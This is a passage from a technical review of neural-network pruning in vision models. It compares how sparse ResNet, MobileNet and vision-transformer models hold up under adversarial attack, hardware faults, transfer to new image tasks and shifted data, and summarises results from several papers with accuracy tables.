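where p_one is the probability that an attack fools a randomly chosen sub-network, and p_two is the probability that it fools two randomly chosen ones at once. If attacks fool each sub-network on half of the images and any two on 15%, RD is 0.7, the threshold that Jung and Song used. They then train the chosen sub-networks together and average their outputs. When the ensemble classifies an image, it adds sub-networks one at a time and stops once the answer is confident and stable.

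With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 48.13% accuracy under AutoAttack at 80% sparsity, against 48.02% for the dense network. With VGG-16, it lost one point. At 95% sparsity, it fell behind at least one of the older methods under AutoAttack, which Jung and Song attribute to very sparse sub-networks varying less.

The ensemble's lead at 80% sparsity is also less clear than Jung and Song's comparison suggests. They measured 45.36% for HARP, but the later re-run in *S2AP* reached 48.86%, slightly above the ensemble, after pruning a dense network that scored 49.36%. They also compared their ensemble with a single dense network, and a dense ensemble might have been more robust than either.

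### Pruned networks with faulty weights

Hardware faults can remove more weights after pruning. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, pruned up to 80% of its smallest weights, and retrained it. They then set random remaining weights to zero to simulate "stuck-at-zero" faults, which permanently zero a weight.

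Dangarikar and Merkel found that, without faults, pruning made little difference to robustness on MNIST. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the dense network had 91.17% robust accuracy and the network at 80% sparsity had 89.59%, with standard deviations of about one percentage point over five runs. This is a mild test, because MNIST is easy and they used only FGSM and PGD.

Faults did far more damage. When they disabled 40% of the remaining weights, robust accuracy fell to 60.47% in the dense network, 81.07% at 40% sparsity and 54.82% at 80%. The standard deviations were as large as 30 points, so these averages do not show that moderate pruning protects against faults. Adversarial training made the network more sensitive to faults, since the clean accuracy of naturally trained networks began to fall only at higher fault rates.

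A stuck-at-zero fault is equivalent to pruning a random weight without retraining. Pruning the smallest 40% of the weights and then retraining left robust accuracy at 91.26%, while random faults in 40% of the dense network's weights lowered accuracy by about 30 points. The network could tolerate losing many of its weights, but only when the smallest were removed and the rest were retrained.

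## How pruned ImageNet networks transfer to new tasks

The other half of Ma and colleagues' hypothesis is that a network needs enough parameters to adapt to a new domain. Iofinova, Peste and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of this in *How Well Do Sparse Imagenet Models Transfer?* They took ResNet-50 networks pruned on ImageNet by different methods, adapted each one to twelve other image tasks, and compared the results.

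Six of the tasks are general: Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 (everyday objects), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD (textures) and SUN397 (scenes). In the other six, which are specialised, a network has to tell apart types of aircraft, birds, cars, flowers, food or pets. The training sets range from 2,040 images for Flowers to 75,750 for Food-101.

Every network received a new, dense final layer and was trained on the new task for 150 epochs, with either linear fine-tuning (only this layer changes) or full fine-tuning (all the weights left after pruning change). The main comparison covers only unstructured pruning, and no method used the new task's images to choose which weights to prune.

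### Three families of pruning method

Progressive sparsification starts from a trained dense network and removes weights in stages, with more training after each stage. Gradual magnitude pruning (GMP) removes the smallest weights. WoodFisher uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight.

Regularisation methods make the network sparse while it is learning ImageNet. Soft threshold reparameterisation (STR) learns a cut-off for each layer and sets smaller weights to zero. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training only the largest. RigL, like FlyingBird, prunes and regrows weights during training, but it does not use adversarial examples. Iofinova and colleagues tested RigL with its standard training schedule and with one five times as long.

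Lottery ticket methods keep only the pruning mask. The version in this study, LTH-T, takes a mask from progressive pruning, applies it to the original dense network's ImageNet weights, and does all retraining on the new task.

### The relative increase in error

Accuracy on the twelve tasks varies widely, so Iofinova and colleagues summarised each method by its relative increase in error,

α = (error of the sparse network − error of the dense network) / error of the dense network,

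averaged over the tasks. A negative value means that the sparse network did better. On SUN397, for example, full fine-tuning gave 64.8% accuracy with the dense network and 63.0% with the best 90%-sparse one. The error rose from 35.2% to 37.0%, so α = 1.8/35.2, or 5.1%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 97.1%, so the error rose from 2.6% to 2.9%, a relative increase (α) of 11.5%. Tiny losses on tasks that the dense network has almost solved can therefore dominate the average α.

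### The best result for each task

The table compares the dense network with the most accurate 90%-sparse network on each task.

| Task | Linear, dense | Linear, best at 90% | Full, dense | Full, best at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 49.2% | 56.6% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Birds | 57.7% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Cars | 53.4% | 60.5% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Flowers | 91.6% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
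| Food-101 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Pets | 92.6% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| Caltech-101 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 84.8% | 84.5% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 91.0% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6% | 74.3% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| DTD | 73.5% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| SUN397 | 60.1% | 59.8% | 64.8% | 63.0% |

Under linear fine-tuning, no task lost more than 0.6 points, and Aircraft and Cars gained more than 7 points. Under full fine-tuning, the largest losses were 1.8 points on SUN397, 1.3 on Caltech-256 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

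These figures overstate how well any one pruned network is likely to transfer, because they use the best method for each task, chosen after the results were known. Under full fine-tuning, five different methods each came first on at least one task. A network pruned with WoodFisher scored 44.0% on Aircraft when only its final layer was trained, five points below the dense network and almost 13 below the best sparse one. Picking the highest of several test scores also favours lucky runs, although the standard deviations here were mostly a few tenths of a point.

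The large gain on Aircraft may also reflect a weakness of the dense ResNet-50. A dense MobileNet, with about a sixth as many weights, reached 54.1% under linear fine-tuning, five points more than the dense ResNet-50. The dense ResNet-50's accuracy fell another eleven points, to 38.2%, when it was trained on ImageNet with label smoothing, which mixes a little of every other class into each correct label. This drop was larger than the gain from the best pruning method.

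Iofinova and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how much better the dense network did with full fine-tuning than with linear fine-tuning. The gap was 34.4 points for Aircraft and 0.8 for Pets. With linear fine-tuning, networks from the regularisation methods tended to do better relative to the dense network on harder tasks, while those from GMP and WoodFisher did not. The pattern held with a different optimiser for the final layer, and in a comparison of AC/DC and GMP on the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

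Higher sparsity did not always lower accuracy under linear fine-tuning. Networks pruned with AC/DC reached 55.1% accuracy on Aircraft at 80% sparsity, 56.6% at 95% and 54.8% at 98%. On Caltech-256, whose everyday objects are closer to ImageNet's, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8% and then 79.8% at the same sparsity levels.

### Why the ranking of methods reverses

The next table shows each method's results at 90% sparsity. The last two columns give the relative increase in error, calculated from the published accuracies and averaged over the twelve tasks. The dense network's ImageNet accuracy was 76.8%.

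| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Filters wholly removed | Linear fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoodFisher | 75.1% | 2.0% | +14.1% | +3.8% |
| GMP | 74.7% | 2.8% | +7.5% | +7.6% |
| AC/DC | 75.2% | 8.5% | −2.1% | +12.2% |
| STR | 74.0% | 2.0% | +3.5% | +26.7% |
| RigL | 73.2% | 1.2% | +7.3% | +16.8% |
| RigL, five times the training | 75.7% | 2.7% | +0.1% | +6.8% |

WoodFisher ranked last of the six methods under linear fine-tuning and first under full fine-tuning. AC/DC ranked first under linear fine-tuning but fourth under full fine-tuning. Their ImageNet accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other.

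Iofinova and colleagues explain the reversal by the location of the zeroed weights. Unstructured pruning can remove every weight in a filter, which then computes nothing, and full fine-tuning cannot restore the filter because the mask stays fixed. The AC/DC network lost 8.5% of its filters this way and the WoodFisher network only 2.0%, so the WoodFisher network had more features left to adapt to the new task. Linear fine-tuning does not change the features, so extra filters help less and performance depends on how useful the existing features already are. The researchers suggest that AC/DC's training acts as regularisation and produces more general features, but they did not test this.

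The explanation fits AC/DC, WoodFisher and GMP but not the other methods. STR removed the same share of filters as WoodFisher, but its average error under full fine-tuning rose seven times as much. Standard RigL removed the fewest filters and still did worse than AC/DC. At 95% sparsity, RigL with longer training removed 9.1% of filters and WoodFisher removed 3.0%, yet average error rose slightly less for the longer-trained RigL (12.5% against 13.6%).

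ImageNet accuracy explains part of the remaining differences, since the STR and standard RigL networks were the least accurate on ImageNet. *SparseProp* (2023) reports a similar link in ResNet-50 networks at 90% to 97% sparsity, whose transfer accuracy fell in proportion to their ImageNet accuracy. But ImageNet accuracy cannot explain why GMP beat AC/DC under full fine-tuning, because GMP started with the lower accuracy of the two.

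*Towards Compute-Optimal Transfer Learning* (2023) provides better evidence that the number of features matters. Caccia, Galashov and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 and, without retraining it on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 25 varied tasks, including text recognition, medical images and faces. One version removed whole channels. Another removed individual kernels but kept every channel, so each layer produced as many features as before but computed each one from fewer inputs.

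Caccia and colleagues compared kernel pruning with channel pruning at equal amounts of computation. Cutting computation by 75% means removing three quarters of the kernels but only half of the channels, because removing a channel also shrinks the next layer. Both methods keep about a quarter of the convolutional weights. The kernel-pruned network, which keeps all its channels, transferred better than the channel-pruned one and about as well as one with unstructured pruning. Its advantage over channel pruning was clearest on object recognition, the kind of task closest to ImageNet, where more of the learned features are probably useful.

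### Transferred lottery tickets

*The Lottery Tickets Hypothesis for Supervised and Self-supervised Pre-training* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) introduced the transfer of masks that LTH-T relies on. Chen and colleagues used three ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. One learned from labels, and the other two (SimCLR and MoCo) learned without labels by comparing altered versions of the same pictures. The researchers repeatedly pruned the smallest weights on the pre-training task, reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values, and fine-tuned the resulting networks on new tasks.

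The table gives the highest sparsity at which the transferred ticket still matched the dense network, to within one standard deviation.

| New task | Labels | SimCLR | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.3% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| VisDA2017 (computer-generated images) | 67.2% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
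| Finding objects in photographs | 73.8% | 48.8% | 73.8% |
| Labelling each pixel of a photograph | 48.8% | 36.0% | 83.2% |

Tickets with about a tenth of the weights were enough for the first four tasks, but VisDA2017 needed a third or more. Chen and colleagues conclude that moving from photographs to computer-generated images requires a larger network. Their fine-tuning settings could also explain the difference. The tickets trained for 182 epochs on the first four tasks, with a starting learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.1. On VisDA2017 they trained for 20 epochs at 0.001, which gave the sparse networks far less chance to recover.

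Transfer performance depends on which weights are pruned as well as how many. Starting from the network pre-trained with labels, Chen and colleagues could remove 95.6% of the weights without loss when they searched for a mask on the object detection task itself, compared with 73.8% when they used the transferred mask. On CIFAR-100, random masks did much worse than masks from magnitude pruning. Beyond about 67% sparsity, a randomly pruned network gained nothing from its pre-trained weights.

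Iofinova and colleagues found that transferred lottery tickets often failed at high sparsity. The table shows LTH-T's accuracy after full fine-tuning, with tasks ordered by the loss at 95% sparsity.

| Task | Training images | Learning rate | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 3,030 | 0.001 | 93.5% | 84.5% | 65.3% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 0.001 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 76.0% |
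| Caltech-256 | 15,420 | 0.001 | 86.1% | 78.6% | 71.8% |
| SUN397 | 19,850 | 0.001 | 64.8% | 58.3% | 51.4% |
| Birds | 32,677 | 0.001 | 72.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| DTD | 3,760 | 0.001 | 76.2% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 0.001 | 93.4% | 91.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.001 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 0.01 | 90.3% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.001 | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
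| Food-101 | 75,750 | 0.001 | 87.3% | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 0.01 | 83.6% | 84.9% | 82.6% |

LTH-T had the highest score of any method on Aircraft at 90% sparsity, but it lost 28.2 points on Caltech-101 at 95% sparsity. WoodFisher lost 1.5 points on Caltech-101 with the same share of weights, so a shortage of parameters cannot be the main reason for LTH-T's loss. Before transfer, WoodFisher retrains the surviving weights on ImageNet, while LTH-T leaves them at values that suited the dense network. Iofinova and colleagues conclude that the retrained weights carry information that the mask alone does not.

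The settings in the table are consistent with this. The five tasks with the smallest losses all had either at least 50,000 training images or a learning rate ten times as high. A network damaged by abrupt pruning probably needs many large training steps to recover, and it did not get them on the small data sets with the low learning rate. Nobody has run LTH-T on Caltech-101 with the higher rate, which would separate the effect of learning rate from that of data set size.

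Cheng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which tickets found by pruning on large data sets such as ImageNet transferred better than tickets found on smaller ones.

### Structured pruning before transfer

In an appendix, Iofinova and colleagues test Ma and colleagues' suggestion that structured pruning is safer for transfer, using a ResNet-50 with its weakest filters removed. This network reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly higher than most of the 90%-sparse networks, and ran 2.2 times as fast as the dense network. Removing filters speeds up a network roughly in line with the number of weights removed, so the filter-pruned network probably kept several times as many weights as the 90%-sparse ones.

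After full fine-tuning, this network's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.8% on Aircraft, from 72.4% to 70.7% on Birds, from 87.3% to 86.3% on Food-101 and from 64.8% to 63.4% on SUN397. The best 90%-sparse unstructured network beat it on nine of the twelve tasks.

That comparison is between one structured network and the best of seven unstructured ones. Against WoodFisher alone, the structured network was worse on eight tasks and better on four. Its average increase in error was 7.6%, twice WoodFisher's 3.8% but the same as that of GMP, a standard unstructured method. Under the hypothesis, the structured network should have done better, since it had more weights and higher ImageNet accuracy.

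Structured pruning had mixed effects on MobileNet. A version that ran in half the time gained two points of accuracy on Aircraft (80.9% to 82.9%) and 0.9 on Cars, but lost 2.4 on Caltech-101 and 2.5 on DTD. It was more accurate than an unstructured AC/DC network at 50% sparsity on five tasks and less accurate on seven. These results are from single runs, and the structured networks came from another research group that used its own training procedure.

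### Longer training on ImageNet

Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues (2023) found in *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* that sparse networks need longer training than dense ones, though most studies train both for the same length of time. Their dense ResNet-50 reached its best ImageNet accuracy after 88 epochs and then began to overfit. The best schedule was 250 epochs at 80% and 90% sparsity, and at least 500 at 95% and 98%. After the standard 100 epochs, a 95%-sparse network had about the same training loss and prediction uncertainty as a dense network after 24 epochs.

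Sparse networks may perform worse partly because their training stops too early, not only because they have fewer parameters. Iofinova and colleagues tested longer AC/DC training at 90% sparsity. The last two columns again show the average increase in error relative to the dense network with standard training.

| Network | Training on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Linear fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
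|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 epochs | 76.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Dense | 200 epochs | 77.1% | +3.3% | −3.0% |
| 90% sparse | 100 epochs | 75.2% | −2.1% | +12.2% |
| 90% sparse | 300 epochs | 76.8% | −5.0% | +4.8% |
| 90% sparse | 500 epochs | 77.2% | −4.8% | +0.3% |

Training a sparse network five times as long removed almost all of the average accuracy loss under full fine-tuning. On SUN397, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.8%, matching the standard dense network, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 83.9% to 85.3%, within 0.3 points of the dense network. The dense network also improved with more training, and after 200 epochs it made slightly fewer errors on average than the best sparse network.

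At 95% sparsity, longer training narrowed the gap between sparse and dense networks but left it larger than at lower sparsity. Kuznedelev and colleagues repeated the twelve transfer tasks with AC/DC networks trained for 100 and 1,000 epochs. Under full fine-tuning, the average increase in error over the dense network fell from 11.2% to 6.2%, while the dense network's result did not change. Under linear fine-tuning, the sparse network made 12.3% fewer errors than the dense one after 100 epochs and 18.2% fewer after 1,000. That advantage may be inflated because they trained with label smoothing. In Iofinova and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing reduced accuracy on Aircraft under linear fine-tuning by 11.0 points for the dense network but only 3.7 points for a 95%-sparse STR network.

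These runs also weaken the explanation based on removed filters. Longer training increased the average share of fully removed channels at 95% sparsity from 8.8% to 16.8%, yet results with full fine-tuning improved. Kuznedelev and colleagues trace the removals to weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Once every weight in a channel is zero, the channel receives no gradient and cannot recover. Many of the channels removed this way may have contributed little.

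AC/DC trains all of its weights for about half the time, so it does not settle whether a network with few parameters could learn as much by itself. RigL is a stricter test, because at 90% sparsity only about a tenth of the weights are active at any point in training. Training RigL five times as long reduced its average increase in error under full fine-tuning from 16.8% to 6.8%. The final network had the same number of weights, so at least ten points of the original increase came from insufficient training. But RigL tries out many different weights over a long run, so the dense network it draws from may still help.

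### Does transfer need many parameters?

The clearest evidence against a simple link between parameter count and transfer is the comparison between MobileNet and a pruned ResNet-50. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights, while a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity keeps about 2.5 million of its 25.5 million. With full fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 pruned with WoodFisher beat the dense MobileNet on all twelve tasks, by 5.0 points on Birds (71.6% against 66.6%) and 1.6 points on SUN397, for example. With linear fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 pruned with AC/DC beat it on every task except Flowers.

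Ma and colleagues cited developers' preference for large ResNets over MobileNet as support for their hypothesis. These results support that preference, but the number of weights left after pruning doesn't explain it, because the pruned ResNet-50 has fewer weights than MobileNet. Either ResNet-50's original size or its different design could explain it. Chen and colleagues compared networks with more similar designs by pruning ResNet-50 and the much larger ResNet-152 to the same number of weights after SimCLR pre-training. The pruned networks from ResNet-152 were consistently more accurate on CIFAR-100. Starting with a large network therefore seems to help, even if most of its weights are removed before it is trained on the new task.

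Pruning reduces transfer accuracy more in small networks. At 90% sparsity, AC/DC lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under full fine-tuning by 3.9 points on Birds and 1.8 on SUN397. It lowered MobileNet's accuracy by about twice as much, 7.1 and 3.6 points. Even at 30% sparsity, where ImageNet accuracy had fully recovered, MobileNet lost 1.4 points on Caltech-101 and 2.2 on DTD, although each figure comes from a single run. Under linear fine-tuning, MobileNet's sparse versions no longer beat the dense network by a meaningful margin.

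The ranking of methods also changed on MobileNet. AC/DC beat M-FAC, a close relative of WoodFisher, on all twelve tasks under full fine-tuning, the opposite of the ResNet-50 result. The best pruning method may therefore depend on the network design.

The results extend to some tasks beyond classification. Iofinova and colleagues transferred object detectors from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, to the smaller Pascal VOC. After transfer, a YOLOv3 detector at 90% sparsity scored 84.0, compared with 86.0 for the dense one. The gap was about the same on COCO (62.4 against 64.2). Among recent vision transformers, larger models also tolerate more pruning, according to *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026).

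## What else affects the transfer of pruned vision models

Before pruning a vision model, a developer has to choose a pretrained model and a set of images for deciding which weights to remove. The downstream task may not be known yet. If the images come from one task, pruning could remove weights needed only for other tasks.

### Pruning with images from one task

Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi (2025), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer*, tested this risk on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights. Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them in a series of blocks. Attention blocks combine information from different patches, while MLP blocks process each patch separately. The study used models pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, on unlabelled images (MoCoV2 and DINO) or on captioned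 images (CLIP).

They built ten tasks from ImageNet, each with ten classes of one type, such as ten kinds of food, bird or vehicle. In each run, they used one task's images to prune between 36% and 83% of the individual weights, then measured accuracy on that task and on the nine others. They had already fitted a linear classifier for each task to the dense model's features, and they did not change these classifiers after pruning. A pruned model could therefore score well only if its features stayed close to the original ones.

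Several of the pruning scores they compared approximate the rise in loss from removing weight θⱼ and adjusting the others to compensate:

εⱼ = θⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the pretrained weights. For a ResNet-50 it has more than 500 trillion entries, so any practical score has to simplify it. Assuming equal curvature in every direction gives the score θⱼ², and ranking weights by this score is magnitude pruning. Using each weight's own curvature gives θⱼ² × Hⱼⱼ. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 then scores 0.4, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 scores 1, so the larger weight is pruned first. A more detailed score also includes interactions between weights in the same layer.

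In ResNet-50, magnitude pruning and the more detailed curvature score preserved accuracy up to high sparsity, both on the task that supplied the images and on the other nine. In the transformers, the two curvature scores worked best, and CLIP lost accuracy earlier than DINO. Retraining a pruned model on the first task never lowered its average accuracy on the others and often raised it. Iurada and colleagues attribute this to broad pretraining, which they think gives different tasks similar loss surfaces near the pretrained weights, so that a weight that matters little for recognising food also matters little for recognising birds.

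The test was easy, though, because all ten tasks came from ImageNet and some of the models had already learned these classes. The researchers also fitted the classifiers, pruned, retrained and tested on the same 50 images per class, so the accuracies measure how well pruning preserved known answers, not how well the models handled new images. Magnitude pruning doesn't use images, so its mask is the same whichever task comes first. Only scores calculated from images, such as the curvature scores, SNIP, GraSP and PX, can test whether images from one task are a safe guide to pruning for another. Models pruned with SNIP, GraSP or PX lost accuracy faster than those pruned with the best curvature scores, both on the task that supplied the images and on the others.

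### Larger transformers and more varied tasks

*Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (October 2026) covers larger models and tasks outside ImageNet, including satellite images, textures and aircraft. Its method removes whole attention heads and MLP neurons and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Each head or neuron has an importance score, and a soft mask turns that score into a factor between 0 and 1 that scales its output. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over 14 pruning levels, and the resulting ranking works for all of them. The study defines sparsity as the share of arithmetic operations removed, not the share of weights.

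Most of the tests use nearest-neighbour evaluation. The pruned model computes features for every training image and for the test image. The procedure then finds the 20 training images with the most similar features to the test image and predicts their most common label. This involves no training, so the result depends entirely on the features. Linear fine-tuning is less sensitive to pruning damage, because the new final layer can learn to rely on the features that pruning damaged least.

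The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy pruned models lost on ImageNet and on average over nine transfer tasks. AugReg and DeiT-III learned from labelled images, DINOv3 from unlabelled images and SigLIPv2 from images with text.

| Model | Operations removed | Test | ImageNet loss | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III ViT-H/14 | 60% | Nearest neighbour | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| AugReg ViT-B/16 | 50% | Nearest neighbour | 24.3 | 17.0 |
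| DINOv3 ViT-H+/16 | 60% | Nearest neighbour | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| SigLIPv2 ViT-G/16 | 50% | Nearest neighbour | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+/16 | 50% | Linear fine-tuning | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| SigLIPv2 ViT-G/16 | 50% | Linear fine-tuning | 12.3 | 17.2 |

Pruning reduced transfer accuracy much less than ImageNet accuracy in the two models trained with labels, DeiT-III and AugReg ViT-B/16, but DINOv3 and SigLIPv2 lost more on the transfer tasks than on ImageNet. AugReg's accuracy on aircraft classification stayed nearly constant, but this is no sign of resilience because the model classified only 24.6% of aircraft correctly before pruning and had little accuracy to lose.

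Averages also hide large differences between tasks. With half of its operations removed, AugReg ViT-B/16 lost more than 30 points on Flowers, Food-101 and CIFAR-100, which require many fine distinctions, but at most 8.1 points on Pets and two sets of satellite and aerial images. SigLIPv2 ViT-G/16 lost 0.8 points on one of the satellite sets and 39.6 on Aircraft. DINOv3 ViT-H+/16 lost at most 6.2 points on any transfer task, and its accuracy on Flowers rose from 90.2% to 97.9%.

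Larger vision models tolerated more pruning. With half of their operations removed, the smallest DeiT-III model lost 33.2 points on ImageNet and the largest lost 5.3. Among DINOv3 models, ViT-B/16 lost 26.1 points and ViT-H+/16 lost 1.8. One likely reason is that a large model keeps far more units when the same percentage is removed. After losing 427 million weights, ViT-H+/16 still has roughly 400 million, several times as many as an unpruned ViT-B/16. Several units in such a large model probably carry similar information, so some can be removed without much loss, although the study didn't test this explanation.

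The number of remaining units cannot be the whole explanation, because starting from a larger model also helped. In a family of six DINO models, pruned versions of the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models were more accurate than the dense 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models that needed the same amount of computation. Chen and colleagues found the same benefit with pruned ResNet-152 networks.

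### Calibration data

Calibration data are the images that a pruning method uses to decide what to remove. By default, *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* uses up to 2,000 ImageNet images. It also repeats the selection with training images from each downstream task. The table shows the nearest-neighbour accuracy of AugReg ViT-B/16 with 40% of its operations removed.

| Task | Dense | Calibrated on ImageNet | Calibrated on the task |
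|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 97.6% | 67.5% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 78.0% |
| Food-101 | 85.1% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 82.4% | 96.1% |
| Textures | 67.5% | 55.4% | 60.4% |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 84.2% | 79.0% | 82.7% |
| Pets | 92.3% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 92.6% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Aircraft | 24.6% | 21.4% | 23.7% |

Both versions require the same amount of computation, and neither changes the remaining weights. Choosing units with the right images avoided 26.6 of the 30.1 points lost on Flowers and 19.9 of the 26.9 lost on CIFAR-100. Most of the damage on these tasks therefore came from removing the wrong units rather than from having too few left. Pets lost little even with ImageNet calibration, probably because many ImageNet classes are cat and dog breeds.

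These results limit how far one can generalise from the experiments of Iurada and colleagues. Although images from one ImageNet task may help identify which units matter for another, ImageNet images were a poor guide to which units matter for flowers. Calibrating with images from the task also has limits. With 60% of the operations removed, it gave an accuracy of only 56.5% on CIFAR-100.

### Pruning while the model adapts

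Calibration on the new task still scores units by what they do in the pretrained model, but some may become useful only after the model has adapted. *Pruning by Block Benefit* (Glandorf and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes P3B, a method that fine-tunes and prunes a transformer at the same time.

P3B attaches a small classifier before and after each attention or MLP block and measures how much the block reduces the classification loss. It lets blocks keep more weights if they reduce the loss more relative to their size. Within each block, soft masks gradually weaken the least important channels but never set them to zero during the search. A channel that looked useless early on can therefore recover if its block becomes more important. Once the masks are final, P3B deletes the masked channels and trains the rest further.

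Glandorf and Rosenhahn took DeiT-S (22.1 million weights) and DeiT-T (5.7 million), both pretrained on ImageNet, and adapted them to CIFAR-100, a dataset of 251 kinds of food, and iNaturalist 2019, which contains photographs of plant and animal species. For the results in the last column, the weights stayed frozen until P3B had chosen the final mask.

| Task | DeiT-S dense | DeiT-S, 50% pruned | DeiT-S, 75% pruned | DeiT-T dense | DeiT-T, 75% pruned | DeiT-T, 75% pruned, frozen |
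|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 69.8% |
| Food | 73.9% | 74.3% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 58.8% |
| iNaturalist | 74.7% | 75.5% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 61.4% | 54.4% |

DeiT-S lost no accuracy at 50% pruning and at most 1.6 points at 75%, even though P3B removes whole channels. The smaller DeiT-T lost 11.2 points on iNaturalist at 75%. Model size therefore mattered even with full fine-tuning and a mask chosen for the task.

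Choosing the mask before DeiT-T had adapted to the new task lowered its score by another 7.0 to 12.5 points. The drop was only 2.6 points on ImageNet, which the model had already been trained on. Part of this difference may come from training time, because the frozen weights had fewer epochs to learn the new task.

A separate experiment supports the explanation that the early mask removed the wrong channels. Glandorf and Rosenhahn fine-tuned a DeiT-S on the food images without pruning it and measured each block's contribution at several stages. In the pretrained model, the deeper blocks contributed almost nothing to recognising the new classes. They became important only late in training, by which time early pruning would have cut them back.

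### Shifted data without retraining

A deployed model may have to process images affected by fog, noise or a new camera without any chance to adapt. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how much pruning a network can withstand under such changes. They call this its prune potential, the highest sparsity at which it still matches the dense network's accuracy on a given test. Suppose a dense network correctly classifies 95% of clear images and 75% of foggy ones. If pruning it to 50% sparsity changes neither figure, but pruning it to 80% lowers only the accuracy on foggy images, to 73%, its prune potential is at least 80% for clear images but lower for foggy ones.

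One study repeatedly pruned and fully retrained networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and labelling individual pixels in photographs. Two of its methods removed weights and two removed filters. In each pair, one method chose what to remove by size alone, and the other also considered typical inputs. The tests included random noise, weather effects and changes in contrast and brightness. Prune potential, the highest sparsity a network can reach without a meaningful loss of accuracy, varied widely between tests and was significantly lower on the harder ones. A sparsity that was safe for ordinary test images could therefore be too high for altered ones.

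This happened even though the pruned networks still behaved much like the originals. For each of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, Liebenwein and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels that best supported one network's prediction and showed them to the other networks. The pruned networks agreed with their dense original more than a separately trained dense network did. A pruned network that closely matches its original on ordinary images therefore may not match it on shifted images.

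They suggest that a network with fewer parameters may get less implicit regularisation from training, meaning the tendency of gradient descent to find solutions that generalise. Adding altered images to the retraining data restored some of the lost robustness despite the low parameter count. They advise pruning fully only if the training data cover every expected shift, moderately if the data cover some, and not at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

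*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2021) is more favourable, arguing that compressing deep networks can improve their robustness to data from outside the training distribution. The two claims are compatible, because showing that compression can help takes only one method and sparsity that work. Prune potential is a stricter test, since it measures how far a particular method can go before accuracy on a particular test falls below the dense network's. Liebenwein and colleagues also tested only methods that alternate pruning and retraining, so their results don't rule out gains from lottery tickets or from networks that are sparse throughout training.

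The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a single network. Jordao and Pedrini's filter-pruned ResNet-50 was more accurate than the dense network on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, but the improvement was two points larger on clean images. The pruned network was therefore more sensitive to corruption as measured by the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy.

Sparsity also matters. In the later *Domain-Aware Pruning* experiments, pruned networks beat dense ones on unseen domains at 40% sparsity but not at 80%.

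### Pruning adversarially trained models for transfer

Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that dense ImageNet models often transfer better when they are pretrained on adversarial examples, even though this lowers their accuracy on ImageNet itself. One proposed reason is that adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns that an attacker can easily change. The remaining features respond to stronger signals, such as overall shape, which are more likely to be useful in other images.

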